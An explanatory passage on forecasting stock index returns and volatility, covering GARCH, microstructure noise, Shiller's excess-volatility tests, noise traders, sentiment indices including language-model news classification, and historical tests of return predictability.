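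In theory, someone who could observe prices continuously would know the variance exactly, but the way people trade makes market prices differ slightly from the underlying value. Economists call these differences microstructure noise. For example, buyers usually pay a little more than sellers receive, so the recorded price bounces between the two even when the underlying value hasn't changed.

Suppose a fund tracks the index and trades randomly at 0.02% above or below its true value, which is one cent on a $50 share. The noise in each return then has a variance of 2 × 0.02², or 0.0008 in squared percentage points. The true variance of the month's return is about 21. With five-minute returns, the noise adds 1.3 to the estimate, an error of 6%. With one-second returns, it adds 393, about 19 times the true variance. Researchers often use intervals of about five minutes, or methods that correct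 for the noise.

Stale prices cause the opposite error in a stock index. If a company's shares last traded at 3 p.m., the closing value of the index leaves out the effect of the final hour's news on those shares, and that effect shows up in the next day's return. This makes daily changes in the index look smoother than they were. In data from 1962 to 1978, Merton estimated that squared daily changes captured only about 59% of the true variance, and he scaled up his estimates to correct for this. The delay also made index returns look predictable from one day to the next, but nobody could profit because the old prices were no longer available.

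### Volatility clustering and GARCH

An accurate measurement of last month's volatility is useful for forecasting because large movements tend to follow large movements, and quiet days tend to follow quiet ones. Economists call this volatility clustering. Periods of high or low volatility can last for years. In Merton's data, annualized volatility was about 46% from mid-1930 to mid-1934 and only 11% from mid-1962 to mid-1966.

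The standard model of clustering is GARCH(1,1), which Tim Bollerslev introduced in 1986 as an extension of Robert Engle's ARCH model. The letters stand for generalized autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity, and heteroskedasticity means changing variance. The model updates its variance forecast after each day:

new variance = ω + α × (latest return)² + β × (old variance)

The return here is measured as the difference from the average daily return, which is close to zero. The forecast combines a constant, the latest surprise and the previous forecast.

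Suppose ω is 0.02, α is 0.10 and β is 0.88, with returns in percent. The long-run variance is ω/(1 − α − β), or 1, so a normal day has a volatility of 1%, about 16% a year. If the index now falls by 3% on a day when the forecast variance was 1, the new forecast is

0.02 + 0.10 × 9 + 0.88 × 1 = 1.80

The volatility forecast for the next day is √1.80, or 1.34%, which is about 21% a year. A forecaster who gave a 95% range of about ±2% for the day of the fall would now give ±2.6%. If the index moves by only 0.5% that next day, the variance forecast for the following day drops to 1.63.

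From there, the forecast behaves like an AR(1) with φ = α + β = 0.98 per day. The gap between the forecast variance and its long-run average halves in about 34 trading days, so forecasts a week or a month ahead are useful, while those a year ahead are close to the average. Unlike returns, volatility is persistent in the way that makes unemployment forecastable.

The update would have been the same if the index had risen by 3%, because squaring removes the sign. In practice, stock volatility usually rises more after falls than after gains, and later versions of the model allow for this. The forecast for the return itself is unchanged at close to zero, but the range around it is wider.

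### Perfect forecasts with a low R²

In the 1990s, some economists doubted that volatility models were useful, because forecasts of daily variance often had a very low R² when compared with the day's squared return. *Answering the Skeptics* (Andersen and Bollerslev, 1998) attributed the low R² to the squared return being a poor measure of the day's variance, not to poor forecasts.

A day's squared return is a very poor measure of that day's volatility. The index can swing by 3% in each direction and close where it started, which gives a squared return of zero on a volatile day. More generally, the squared return equals the true variance multiplied by an unpredictable random number that averages 1 but is often near zero and sometimes above 4.

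The GARCH model above shows how much this matters. Suppose the model is exactly right, so that each day's variance forecast is perfect. The R² of those forecasts against squared returns is then

α² / (1 − β² − 2αβ) = 0.01 / 0.0496 ≈ 20%

With normally distributed shocks, the R² of perfect volatility forecasts against squared daily returns can never be higher than a third, whatever the values of α and β. If the outcome is instead the sum of the day's 78 squared five-minute returns, the same forecasts have an R² of about 95%, ignoring microstructure noise.

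The working-paper version, Andersen and Bollerslev's *Answering the Critics*, reports that standard models forecast the underlying volatility very accurately from one day to the next. In *Modeling and Forecasting Realized Volatility*, Andersen, Bollerslev and colleagues (2003) forecast a measure like the five-minute one directly and found that a simple autoregression worked well for the volatility of the dollar's exchange rates with the German mark and the yen. The direction of both exchange rates is hard to predict, much like that of a stock index.

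A better measure of the outcome can't raise the R² of return forecasts in the same way, because a month's return is known exactly at the end of the month and is what the investor earns. A return forecast with an R² of 0.5% therefore leaves 99.5% of the variance in the investor's return unexplained.

### Why traders don't remove volatility patterns

Market efficiency doesn't require volatility to be unpredictable. Suppose everyone knows that the index will move by 3% tomorrow instead of the usual 1%, but a rise and a fall are equally likely. Neither buying the index nor selling it short earns anything on average, so the forecast gives no one a reason to do either. If people instead expected a return of 3%, they would buy today and push up the price.

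Traders can bet on volatility with options, which give the holder the right to buy or sell at a fixed price. A pair of options, one to buy and one to sell, pays more the further the index moves in either direction. If traders expect a volatile month, they bid up the price of the pair until it reflects their forecast. The forecast can then be accurate but unprofitable, as an accurate unemployment forecast would be on Polymarket if every trader there already knew it.

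Forecastable volatility could still make returns slightly forecastable if investors demanded a higher premium in risky times. In one of Merton's models, the premium is proportional to variance. Its estimates of the monthly premium had a standard deviation of 1.03 percentage points, compared with 5.88 for returns. Even if the model were exactly right, it would therefore explain only about 3% of the variation in returns. In a second model, where the premium is proportional to volatility, the figure is 0.9%. An investor would also gain less from such forecasts than the table of Sharpe ratios suggests, because the highest expected returns would come in the riskiest months.

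The evidence for this link is mixed. Kassa, Wang and Yan (2023) found that the relation between expected return and risk was stronger in expansions than in recessions, although volatility is usually highest in recessions. Eraker's finding that prices did not reliably recover as volatility faded also suggests that volatility is a weak guide to returns.

### Forecasting the direction of the index

Volatility forecasts help a little with direction. Peter Christoffersen and Francis Diebold showed that the sign of a return can be forecast even if its average never changes. If returns are normally distributed, the probability that stocks will beat bills next month depends on their expected premium over bills divided by volatility. A positive premium makes stocks more likely than not to beat bills, but higher volatility brings the odds closer to even.

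| Annualized volatility | Chance that stocks beat bills next month |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57% |
| 16% | 54% |
| 40% | 52% |

A forecaster who knows that volatility is 40% therefore has good reason to be less confident of a gain. But the probability of a gain never falls below 50%, so this method would never predict a loss. The improvement in accuracy is also tiny. If volatility were 10% in half of all months and 40% in the rest, a forecaster who always gave the average probability would have a Brier score of 0.2482, compared with 0.2475 for one who knew the volatility.

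How much volatility forecasts help in predicting the direction of returns also depends on the horizon. At an annual volatility of 16%, the chance of a gain over a single day is only 51% because the average daily return is so small, and better volatility forecasts barely change that chance. Over a year, the chance is about 65%, but most of the information in today's volatility has faded by then. Christoffersen and Diebold concluded that direction should be easiest to forecast over periods of a few months.

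*A new decomposition approach to modeling financial returns* (2026) extends this idea by modeling the size of each return first and then its sign given that size. In a test of 487 out-of-sample forecasts, models of this type gave some of the most robust results. Ordinary linear regressions always had a larger squared error than the historical average.

### Finance chiefs' ranges for the S&P 500

Forecasters who can't predict next year's return can still give a realistic range for it if they have a reasonable estimate of volatility. With a premium of 6% and a volatility of 16%, an 80% range for the excess return runs from about −14% to 27%.

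Many executives give much narrower ranges. *Managerial Miscalibration*, by Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, covers more than 13,300 forecasts of stock market returns that senior finance executives at US companies made over ten years. The executives gave low and high values that should have contained the return 80% of the time, but it fell between them only 36% of the time.

The executives' ranges averaged 14.5 points, while the 10th and 90th percentiles of actual returns were 42.2 points apart, according to McGraw Hill's *Overconfident CFOs*, a textbook note on the survey. These figures fit the example well. If annual volatility is 16%, a 14.5-point range centered on the true average will contain the outcome about 35% of the time.

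The survey period included the 2008 financial crisis, but the executives also underestimated how much returns could vary in calmer years. When markets were uncertain, they lowered the bottom of their ranges, though not by enough, and their ranges were least reliable at those times. Executives whose ranges were too narrow for the market tended to make the same mistake for their own companies.

The executives' central forecasts were much better than their ranges. Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, followed individual finance chiefs through 14,800 one-year forecasts of the S&P 500 and found no systematic bias in the returns they predicted. After a return fell outside an executive's range, the executive widened the next range by about 7.5 points on average. It needed to be another 23.1 points wider to be accurate, according to a passage Benefits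 Canada quotes from the study. Even the executives with the longest forecasting records never made their ranges wide enough.

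## Where does the noise in index returns come from, and does investor sentiment help?

An index can lose a fifth of its value in a few weeks, while the dividends of the companies in it usually change slowly. Much of the movement in stock prices is not followed by matching changes in dividends. Economists disagree about whether this movement comes from changes in the return investors require or from investor sentiment, meaning optimism or pessimism that the available facts do not justify. Sentiment may well move prices a lot, but even a sentiment index designed to forecast the US market explained only about 1% of the variation in monthly returns.

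### Shiller's variance bound

Shiller tested whether later dividends could justify the movements of the US stock market between 1871 and 1979. For each year, he calculated what the index would have been worth to someone who knew all future dividends and discounted them at a constant rate. This is the perfect-foresight price, p*. He had no dividends after 1978, so he set the final value of p* equal to the average price over the whole period. He also removed inflation and long-run growth from prices and dividends.

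If the actual price p is the best possible forecast of p*, it takes two steps to show how much p can vary.

1. p* = p + u, where the forecast error u is uncorrelated with p. Otherwise investors could use p itself to improve the forecast.
2. Therefore var(p*) = var(p) + var(u), so var(p) cannot be larger than var(p*).

A good forecast varies less than the thing it forecasts, but the index varied much more than p*. Its standard deviation was 50.1, more than five times the limit of 9.0, which is the standard deviation of p*. For the 30 stocks that made up the Dow Jones Industrial Average in 1928, followed until 1979, the standard deviation was 13 times the limit. Shiller compared this to a weather forecaster whose forecasts swing wildly while the actual temperature hardly changes.

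Even the Great Depression barely lowered p*, because p* averages dividends over decades. Real dividends on the S&P index were substantially below their long-run path, by 10% to 25%, only in 1933, 1934, 1935 and 1938. Those four years of low dividends cannot justify the crash of 1929 to 1932.

In *Stock Prices Still Move Too Much For Dividends But Less So*, Anghel and Caraiani repeated the test on data from 1963 to 2018 and found that the excess volatility was still large but had fallen by about a third.

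### Statistical objections

Shiller's bound applies to true variances, but he had to estimate them from only one century of data. Because p* moves so slowly, a century contains few independent swings, and the measured variance of p* tends to be too low. Kleidon (1985), in *Bias in Small Sample Tests of Stock Price Rationality*, showed that this bias was severe, though apparently not enough to explain violations as large as Shiller's.

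Shiller's assumption that dividends fluctuate around a fixed growth path was a bigger problem. Under that assumption, a bad year has little effect on the forecast for dividends decades later. If dividends are closer to a random walk, a 20% fall lowers the forecast for every later year by 20%, and the price should fall by 20% too. Kleidon (1986), in *Variance Bounds Tests and Stock Price Valuation Models*, simulated dividends of this kind and found that rational prices could produce results like Shiller's.

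Marsh and Merton (1986), in *Dividend Variability and Variance Bounds Tests for the Rationality of Stock Market*, showed that if managers smooth dividends by setting them according to an average of past share prices, the inequality is exactly reversed, and rational prices vary more than p* in the data. Any set of prices will therefore violate the bound implied by one of the two assumptions about dividends.

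*On the Current State of the Stock Market Rationality Hypothesis* (Merton, 1985) illustrates the problem with a company that will pay no dividends for many years. Its p* on any date is the final share price discounted back to that date, so p* follows a smooth curve. The actual price moves with every piece of news, so it will look far too volatile beside p* even if investors never make a mistake.

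Later tests avoided these problems. Kenneth West's *Dividend Innovations and Stock Price Volatility* (1986) derived a limit on the size of price surprises that holds even if dividends have no fixed growth path, and long US data series also violated that limit. LeRoy and Steigerwald's *Volatility* (1995) added random noise to rational prices in 117-year simulations and compared how often several tests detected it.

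Shiller's simple bound could barely distinguish prices with noise from prices without it. In one typical case, it rejected the rational model in 4% of simulations with noise and 3% without. A better test checks whether the variance of prices plus a multiple of the variance of returns equals the variance of p*, as the rational model requires however much investors know about the future. The best version of this test detected the noise at least 97% of the time. A regression of each year's return on the previous year's detected it only 40% to 65% of the time. Noise can therefore be obvious in the level of prices but hard to find in returns. In actual US data, the better test still shows excess volatility.

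All these tests assume a constant required return, so they can't show that investors are irrational. Shiller calculated that, to explain the movements in the S&P index, the required real return would need a standard deviation of at least 4.4 percentage points and a normal range of about −4% to 13.5% a year. He considered this implausibly large, but many economists now think required returns vary a lot.

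Investors may also have worried about disasters that never happened. Between 1930 and 1934, returns were almost three times as volatile as in the other years from 1926 to 1978. Merton pointed out that some people at the time may have expected mass bankruptcies or the nationalization of industry. Shiller accepted that such fears could have been reasonable but objected that nobody can test an explanation based on events that did not occur.

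### News about dividends and news about discount rates

If required returns can change, an index can fall for two reasons. Investors may expect lower dividends, or they may discount the same dividends at a higher rate. The Campbell–Shiller approximation, which gave the value of κ in the earlier dividend example, separates the two:

unexpected return = N(d) − N(r)

N(d) is the change in the expected value of Δd₁ + κΔd₂ + κ²Δd₃ + …, where Δd₁ is dividend growth this month, Δd₂ is growth next month, and so on. N(r) is the change in the expected value of κr₂ + κ²r₃ + …, where r₂ is next month's return. N(r) has a minus sign because, if dividends stay the same, buyers can earn more in future only by paying less now. The decomposition is close to an accounting identity, so it holds whether or not investors are rational.

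A small change in the discount rate can move prices a lot if it lasts. Suppose the expected monthly return rises by 0.1 percentage points and then fades with a monthly persistence φ of 0.98. With κ at 0.996, the index falls immediately by about 4.2%.

John Campbell's *A Variance Decomposition for Stock Returns* (1990) estimated the size of each part from US monthly data for 1927 to 1988.

| Source of the variance of unexpected returns | Share |
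|---|---|
| News about dividends | One-third |
| News about future returns | One-third |
| The tendency of the two to occur together | One-third |

The last row is positive because bad news about dividends tended to coincide with a rise in expected returns, and both lower prices. *What Moves the Stock and Bond Markets?* (1991), by Campbell and John Ammer, attributed most of the variation in postwar excess stock returns to news about future excess returns.

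These shares are less certain than they look. Researchers usually estimate discount-rate news with a model that forecasts returns, then count whatever is left as dividend news. A weak forecasting model therefore distorts both. Long Chen and Xinlei Zhao applied the method to Treasury bonds, whose payments are fixed, and still got a result that attributed a substantial part of the price movements to news about payments.

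Next month's return can be almost unpredictable even if changes in discount rates drive much of the variation in returns. Suppose they account for half of the variance of monthly returns and expected returns have a φ of 0.98. The best forecast then has an R² of only 0.7%, because the price reacts to the whole change in discount rates at once, while the resulting higher or lower returns are spread over many years.

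### Required returns or moods?

The joint-hypothesis problem applies here too. Prices may fall in a recession because people who fear for their jobs demand a higher return on stocks, or because investors become too pessimistic. Later returns would be high in either case, so economists have looked for evidence beyond prices and returns.

Lansing and colleagues cite several studies in which surveyed investors expected high returns after prices had risen and when the price-dividend ratio was high, although returns after such periods have tended to be low. If investors knowingly accepted low returns when stocks were expensive, they should have reported low expectations instead.

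Klaus Adam, Albert Marcet and Juan Pablo Nicolini built a model around this behavior in *Stock Market Volatility and Learning* (2016). Its investors do not know how fast share prices grow on average, so they estimate it from recent growth. When prices rise, investors expect more growth and bid prices up further. Prices eventually return to a level that dividends can support, so the model produces booms and busts even though each investor acts sensibly given their beliefs.

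Trading itself also seems to create volatility. Merton describes research by Kenneth French and Richard Roll on a period in the 1960s when the US stock market closed every Wednesday. Businesses and government offices stayed open on those days, so economic news arrived as usual. Yet prices moved less over periods that included a closed Wednesday than over equally long periods of normal trading. This could mean traders add noise, though Merton notes that investors also learn from prices and so have less information when the market is closed.

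In *Sources of Return Predictability*, Gafka, Savor and Wilson (2023) separated days with scheduled US announcements of inflation, unemployment or interest rate decisions from all other trading days. Only returns on announcement days were followed by changes in perfect-foresight prices in the same direction, so they concluded that Shiller's excess volatility was confined to non-announcement days.

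They also found that most well-known predictors of stock returns, including the price-dividend ratio, worked only on days without announcements. More direct measures of risk, such as recent stock volatility and the extra yield on risky corporate bonds, worked only on announcement days. This suggests that most predictors forecast the correction of noise rather than the reward for risk. But the link between announcement-day returns and later fundamentals was weak, with t-statistics of about 1.8 in quarterly data and 1.7 in annual data. Important company news also arrives on days without announcements, so not all the movement on those days is noise.

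### Noise traders

The economist Fischer Black made noise a central idea in finance with his 1986 lecture *Noise*. He described people, now known as noise traders, who trade on worthless signals as if they were information. Black thought markets need them. If everyone who wanted to trade had good information, an offer to sell would itself be a reason not to buy, and there would be little trading in individual stocks. But noise traders also push prices away from true value. Black suggested calling a market efficient if its prices are between half and twice the true value, and guessed that at least 90% of markets meet this standard at least 90% of the time.

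Informed investors could in principle correct these errors by buying underpriced assets and selling overpriced ones. Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann showed in 1990 why they may not do so fully. Their model has two assets that pay the same certain dividend, r, every period. Anyone can exchange the first for cash at a price of 1 at any time. The second is in fixed supply, so its price depends on what the next buyers will pay.

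A fraction μ of investors are noise traders, who overestimate the second asset's next price by a random amount ρₜ, with an average of ρ* and a standard deviation of σ. The others forecast correctly. Everyone buys in one period and has to sell in the next. With A as the investors' aversion to risk, the price of the second asset is

1 + μ(ρₜ − ρ*)/(1 + r) + μρ*/r − Aμ²σ²/(r(1 + r)²)

The 1 is the value of the dividends. The second term is the noise traders' current mood relative to their usual one, and the third is the effect of their average optimism. The last is a discount that all investors demand because they don't know what the noise traders' mood will be when they have to sell.

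Suppose r is 5%, half of investors are noise traders, they are neither optimistic nor pessimistic on average, σ is 0.2 and A is 1. The second asset then has an average price of about 0.82, with a standard deviation of about 0.10, even though its dividends are riskless. Someone who could hold it forever would earn 6.1% instead of 5%. The informed investors in the model can't do this because they must sell next period, when the price may be even lower.

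Noise traders can also earn more on average than informed investors. If they tend to be too optimistic, they hold more of the asset whose price is risky and collect more of the extra return. They may therefore survive in the market, although economists such as Milton Friedman had argued that bad speculators would lose their money and disappear.

Fund managers have a similar problem. Suppose an index worth 100 trades at 80, and the gap closes by 2% of its size each month. Over three months, a fund that buys the index can expect to gain about 1.5% more than the index's normal average return. Quarterly volatility is about 8%, so there is still a 43% chance that the index will return less than that average. Clients who judge the fund by that quarter may withdraw their money, forcing the manager to sell when the index is most underpriced. Shleifer and Robert Vishny called such obstacles limits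 to arbitrage.

### How large mispricing can escape detection

In the model of De Long and his coauthors, investors' mood changes completely each period, so prices tend to revert quickly to their average and returns are fairly easy to predict. If moods last for years, the mispricing can be just as large and leave almost no trace in monthly returns, as Summers showed in 1986.

Suppose an index differs from its true value by m, which has a standard deviation of 20% and follows a monthly AR(1) with φ = 0.98. The true value changes unpredictably, and annual volatility is 16%, or 4.6% a month.

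1. The monthly change in m has a variance of 2(1 − φ) × 20², or 16 squared percentage points. The total variance of monthly returns is 21.3, so changes in mispricing account for three-quarters of it.
2. On average, 2% of any mispricing disappears each month. If the index is 20% too high, next month's expected return is only 0.4 points lower than normal.
3. The covariance of successive monthly returns is −(1 − φ)² × 20², or −0.16. Dividing by 21.3 gives an autocorrelation of −0.0075.
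4. With N months of data, the standard error of an estimated autocorrelation is about 1/√N. For −0.0075 to be two standard errors from zero, N must be about 71,000 months, or 5,900 years.

Summers used larger numbers but reached a similar result. In his example, φ was also 0.98, mispricing had a variance of 0.08 (a standard deviation of 28%), and unpredictable changes in value had a monthly variance of 0.001. These figures imply a monthly volatility of 6.5% and an autocorrelation of −0.0076. If the autocorrelation is rounded to −0.008 and the threshold is 1.96 standard errors, an even chance of detecting the pattern requires just over 5,000 years of data, as Summers reported.

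Past returns are therefore a very poor guide to mispricing. A forecaster who could observe investors' mood directly would do only slightly better. The table uses the first example, with mispricing of 20%.

| What the forecaster knows | Monthly R² | Data needed for an expected t-statistic of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Last month's return | 0.006% | 5,900 years |
| A sentiment index that has a correlation of 0.5 with mispricing | 0.19% | 177 years |
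| The exact mispricing | 0.75% | 44 years |

Even someone who knew exactly how overpriced the index was could explain less than 1% of the variation in monthly returns. An R² of 0.75% would be valuable to an investor, as in the previous section, but nobody observes mispricing exactly, so a realistic sentiment index could measure something that drives most of the market's movements and still seem useless for forecasting.

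Autocorrelation is easier to detect in returns over longer periods. In the same example, successive five-year returns have an autocorrelation of −0.22, but detecting it would still take about 400 years of separate five-year periods. Eugene Fama and Kenneth French reported a much stronger pattern in 1988. According to LeRoy and Steigerwald, returns over three to five years predicted about 35% of the variation in returns over the next three to five. But other researchers found that much or all of this evidence disappeared without the data from the 1930s, and economists still disagreed about who was right.

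In *Stock Market Prices Do Not Follow Random Walks*, by contrast, Lo and MacKinlay found a positive correlation between weekly returns, most of which came from small stocks. They note that this does not support the idea that prices revert to a stable value. But it doesn't rule out slow-moving mispricing, because the effect on weekly returns would be too small to notice.

### Sentiment indices

Malcolm Baker and Jeffrey Wurgler published the most widely used sentiment index in 2006. It combines six measures that tend to rise or fall with enthusiasm for stocks, including the number of companies going public, how much their shares gain on the first day, and how actively people trade. They also made a version that removes the part related to economic growth and recessions, because people have good reasons to be more optimistic when the economy is doing well.

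The index was most useful for comparing stocks. After periods of high sentiment, young, small, unprofitable and volatile companies had relatively low returns. These companies are the hardest to value and their shares are the hardest to sell short, so it makes sense that sentiment would affect them most. The index is much less informative about the whole market, where large and established companies have most of the weight.

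In 2015, Dashan Huang, Fuwei Jiang, Jun Tu and Guofu Zhou built a new index from the same six measures to forecast the market as a whole. Baker and Wurgler's weights captured as much as possible of what the measures had in common, which could include shared errors. Huang and his coauthors gave more weight to measures that had been more closely related to later returns. In monthly forecasts for 1985 to 2010, their index had an out-of-sample R² of 1.23%, while the original index's was close to zero.

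That would be a very good result if it lasted. It is higher than the 0.75% that perfect knowledge of mispricing would give in the example above. Larger mispricing alone could not explain it, because the R² in that example cannot exceed 1% when φ is 0.98. Moods would also have to fade faster. But 26 years is a short test, and a true R² of 1.23% would give an expected t-statistic of only about 2 over that period. Choosing weights by their relation to returns also risks fitting chance patterns, and estimating them from the full period would introduce look-ahead contamination.

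Amit Goyal, Ivo Welch and Athanasse Zafirov later re-examined 29 newer predictors, including the index, with data through 2021. More than a third were no longer significant even in the data used to fit them, and half of the others forecast poorly out of sample. A high R² in the original article is therefore weak evidence that a predictor will continue to work.

Lansing and colleagues tried a simpler measure, the change over a year in the University of Michigan's survey of consumer sentiment. On its own, it did not reliably predict the next month's excess return, but it worked better when multiplied by the latest monthly change in excess returns. A model with this product and seven other predictors, including their measure of odd Treasury prices, had an adjusted R² of 8.3% for 1990 to 2020. That is far more than competition among traders should allow, but it is an in-sample figure, and they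 had chosen the model's variables partly by experiment. In the last ten years of the data, only the price-dividend ratio was still significant.

Lansing and colleagues also interpreted sentiment differently, as an indirect measure of risk, because other researchers had found that it helps predict how volatile stocks will be. So even a sentiment index that reliably forecast returns would not prove that moods cause mispricing.

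### Newspapers, Twitter and language models

Newspapers can be used to measure investor sentiment daily, while surveys and counts of new share issues are available monthly at best. Paul Tetlock measured the pessimism of a daily *Wall Street Journal* column about the stock market from 1984 to 1999, using a program that counted words in categories such as negative or weak. When pessimism was one standard deviation higher than usual, the Dow Jones Industrial Average's return the next day was about 0.08 percentage points lower. Prices recovered most of this difference within a week.

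The recovery suggests that the column reflected or influenced mood and did not contain lasting news about value. But the effect is tiny: if daily returns have a standard deviation of about 1%, pessimism explains less than 1% of their variation. A forecast of the month's return would capture almost none of the effect, which has usually disappeared by then. Trading costs could easily exceed 0.08%. Diego García later studied a century of financial columns in *The New York Times* and found that their tone predicted returns mainly during recessions.

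Johan Bollen, Huina Mao and Xiaojun Zeng made a much more impressive claim in 2011. They sorted almost 10 million Twitter messages from 2008 by mood and reported that a measure of calmness helped predict the Dow a few days later. Their best model got the Dow's daily direction right about 87% of the time.

That figure means 13 correct predictions over 15 trading days in December 2008. Before that, Bollen and his coauthors had tested seven mood measures at seven delays. On average, two or three of 49 such tests would look significant at the usual 5% level even if mood had no effect. In 2017, Michael Lachanski and Steven Pav tried to reproduce the study with a longer series of messages and found no credible evidence that Twitter mood could forecast the index from day to day.

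An accuracy of 87% should have raised doubts anyway, because competing traders would soon have removed such a profitable pattern.

Language models capture the meaning of text much better than word-counting programs. In a 2025 study, Jian Chen, Guohao Tang, Guofu Zhou and Wu Zhu used ChatGPT to classify front-page news from *The Wall Street Journal* as good or bad for the stock market. Good news predicted higher market returns, especially in downturns, which suggests that investors reacted to it too slowly. Bad news moved prices when it came out but did not help predict later returns. DeepSeek and other language models did worse than ChatGPT.

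Look-ahead contamination is a serious problem in such tests, because a language model may have learned during training what happened after a headline appeared. Paul Glasserman and Caden Lin checked for this in company news by removing the companies' names. This improved the forecasts, so the model's general associations with the companies had apparently hurt accuracy more than look-ahead had helped it. The check is harder to use for the whole market, because a front page about the collapse of a large investment bank in September is easy to date even without the bank's name.

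The safest solution is to use only news that appeared after the model's training ended, as Lopez-Lira and Tang did for individual companies. With thousands of companies, a year or two of headlines provides plenty of data. For the whole market, two years provide only 24 monthly returns. Detecting an R² of 1% takes about 33 years of returns, so nobody will know for a long time whether today's language models can forecast monthly index returns from sentiment.

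### Samuelson's dictum

Paul Samuelson had proved that properly anticipated prices change unpredictably, but he did not think the whole stock market was always priced correctly. *Stock Return Predictability* (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2022) quotes his view that modern markets show "considerable micro efficiency" but "considerable macro inefficiency". He meant that the price of one stock relative to others is usually about right, while whole indices can drift above or below their value in long waves. Economists call this Samuelson's dictum.

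One reason to expect this is that traders can offset most of the risk of a bet against one stock by buying similar ones, but not the risk of a bet against the whole market.

Averaging stocks into an index also increases the share of variance due to investors' mood. Suppose news about a company moves its share price by a typical 10% a month, while changes in the general mood move all shares by 3%. Mood accounts for 8% of the variance of a single stock. In an index of 500 such companies with equal weights, the company news mostly cancels out, and mood accounts for 98%. Mood's share would be lower in a real index, because news about the economy affects many companies at once and would not cancel out.

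Jeeman Jung and Robert Shiller tested the dictum in 2005 on 49 US companies with data from 1926 to 2001. Companies with high prices relative to dividends tended to have faster dividend growth later, as they should if investors can tell good prospects from bad. But for the 49 companies combined, a high price relative to dividends did not predict faster growth. These companies were not typical, because all of them survived for 75 years.

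Tuomo Vuolteenaho's return decomposition for individual companies supports the same view. For a typical stock, the variance of news about cash flows was more than twice that of news about expected returns. But changes in expected returns were similar across companies, while most of the cash-flow news canceled out in large portfolios. This fits Samuelson's dictum, though it would also fit a rational market in which required returns rise and fall for all stocks together.

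Stalla-Bourdillon found evidence against a simple version of the dictum. He reasoned that if indices are less efficient than their parts, their returns should be easier to forecast. He combined 23 forecasting models and compared their out-of-sample R² for the US market with that for its sectors since the war. The sectors were sometimes easier to forecast than the market and sometimes harder, with no lasting difference. He also found that predictability due to mispricing was higher in strongly rising markets, while predictability due to changing compensation for risk was higher in recessions, so both explanations of index movements may be right at different times.

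Sectors are a poor substitute for single companies, though, because each sector is an average of many stocks. Short-run forecasts are also a weak test of Samuelson's claim, which was about long waves in the level of prices. In the example with 16% annual volatility, the index is typically mispriced by 20%, yet a forecaster who knew the exact mispricing could explain only 0.75% of the variation in monthly returns. The market could therefore have large waves of mispricing and still be no easier to forecast than its sectors.

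## Has any method reliably beaten the historical average return?

Few methods have forecast US stock returns better than the historical average for long, and none by enough to make next month's return easy to predict. Researchers have reported successes for almost a century, but most faded when someone tested the method on later data or removed information that investors didn't have at the time.

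### Cowles and the professional forecasters

In his 1933 article *Can Stock Market Forecasters Forecast?*, the American investor Alfred Cowles examined the predictions that 24 financial publications had made about the US market between January 1928 and June 1932. By his calculation, an investor following a typical publication would have earned about 4% a year less than one following random forecasts. Cowles then drew cards to generate predictions for 24 imaginary forecasters, and found that the best publication did little better than the luckiest of them.

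He also studied the editorials of William Peter Hamilton, who edited *The Wall Street Journal* until 1929. Hamilton changed his view of the market 90 times, and 45 of the changes would have made money. His followers would have earned about 12% a year, compared with 15.5% for someone who held stocks throughout. But they would have taken less risk, because they would have been out of the market some of the time. Stephen Brown, William Goetzmann and Alok Kumar adjusted for this in 1998 and concluded that Hamilton had done better than the market.

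### Dividend yields and long horizons

By the 1980s, economists were mostly testing regressions. Their favorite predictor was the dividend yield, a year's dividends divided by the share price. If investors require a high return, they pay little for each dollar of dividends, so a high yield should come before high returns.

Eugene Fama and Kenneth French reported in 1988 that dividend yields explained less than 5% of the variation in monthly and quarterly returns, but often more than 25% of the variation in returns over two to four years. This suggested that investors could forecast returns over those longer periods fairly well.

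Robert Stambaugh described one problem with such regressions in 1999. When the index jumps, the return is high and the yield falls, because both depend on the price. A regression on a short sample also tends to underestimate how persistent a slow-moving series is. Together, these effects make the yield look like a better predictor than it is. The average bias in the estimated slope is about

−b × (1 + 3φ) / T

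where b is the typical change in the unexpected return when the yield is one unit higher than expected, φ is the yield's persistence and T is the number of observations. In annual US data from 1926 to 2004, b is about −0.9 and φ about 0.94, so the bias is 0.9 × 3.82 / 78, or 0.044. The estimated slope was about 0.10, meaning that a yield 10% above normal predicted an extra percentage point of return over the next year. Bias could account for almost half of that.

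Forecasts over long horizons are also hard to test, because eighty years of data contain 76 overlapping five-year returns but only 16 separate ones. In *The Myth of Long-Horizon Predictability* (2008), Jacob Boudoukh, Matthew Richardson and Robert Whitelaw showed that results at different horizons provide little independent evidence. Even if the dividend yield had no predictive power, the slopes estimated for one-year and two-year returns would have a correlation of 99%, and those for one-year and five-year returns 94%. A chance finding at one year would therefore usually appear at five years too.

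The R² would also grow with the horizon. With φ at 0.94, an R² of 4% for one-year returns implies roughly 16% for five-year returns, whether the 4% reflects real predictability or chance. So the larger R² values that Fama and French found at long horizons are not much stronger evidence than the small ones at short horizons.

### Cochrane's argument from dividends

John Cochrane defended predictability in *The Dog That Did Not Bark* (2008), named after the Sherlock Holmes story in which a silent dog is the clue. Dividend yields vary a lot. If they return to normal over time, high yields must be followed by either high returns or slow dividend growth. In the Campbell–Shiller approximation, the two slopes satisfy

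slope for returns − slope for dividend growth = 1 − κφ

With κ at 0.96 and φ at 0.94, the right side is about 0.1, so if returns are unpredictable, the slope for dividend growth must be about −0.1. In the data it was close to zero, so high yields did not predict slow dividend growth.

Cochrane simulated a world in which returns were unpredictable. The slope for returns was at least as high as the actual one in about 22% of his simulations, which is weak evidence against such a world. But the slope for dividend growth was at least as high as the actual one in fewer than 2% of them.

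The argument depends on dividends behaving consistently, and they may not have done so. Long Chen found in 2009 that the dividend yield did predict dividend growth before the Second World War, a pattern that later disappeared. Companies also smooth their dividends, which makes changes in growth harder to detect.

Even if Cochrane is right that expected returns vary, investors may not have been able to use the dividend yield to forecast them. They would have had to estimate the slope relating returns to the yield from the data available at the time, and Cochrane accepted that their forecasts could easily have been worse than the historical average.

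### Welch and Goyal's test

Welch and Goyal (2007), in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, asked whether an investor could have used any of the well-known predictors to forecast the S&P 500's equity premium in real time. They tested all of them in the same way, with annual data from as early as 1872 and monthly data from 1927, up to 2005.

Their predictors included

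- share prices relative to dividends, earnings or the book value of companies;
- the volatility of recent returns;
- how many shares companies had issued;
- Treasury bill rates, bond yields and the gaps between them;
- inflation, business investment relative to the capital stock, and a measure called cay, which compares consumption with wealth and income.

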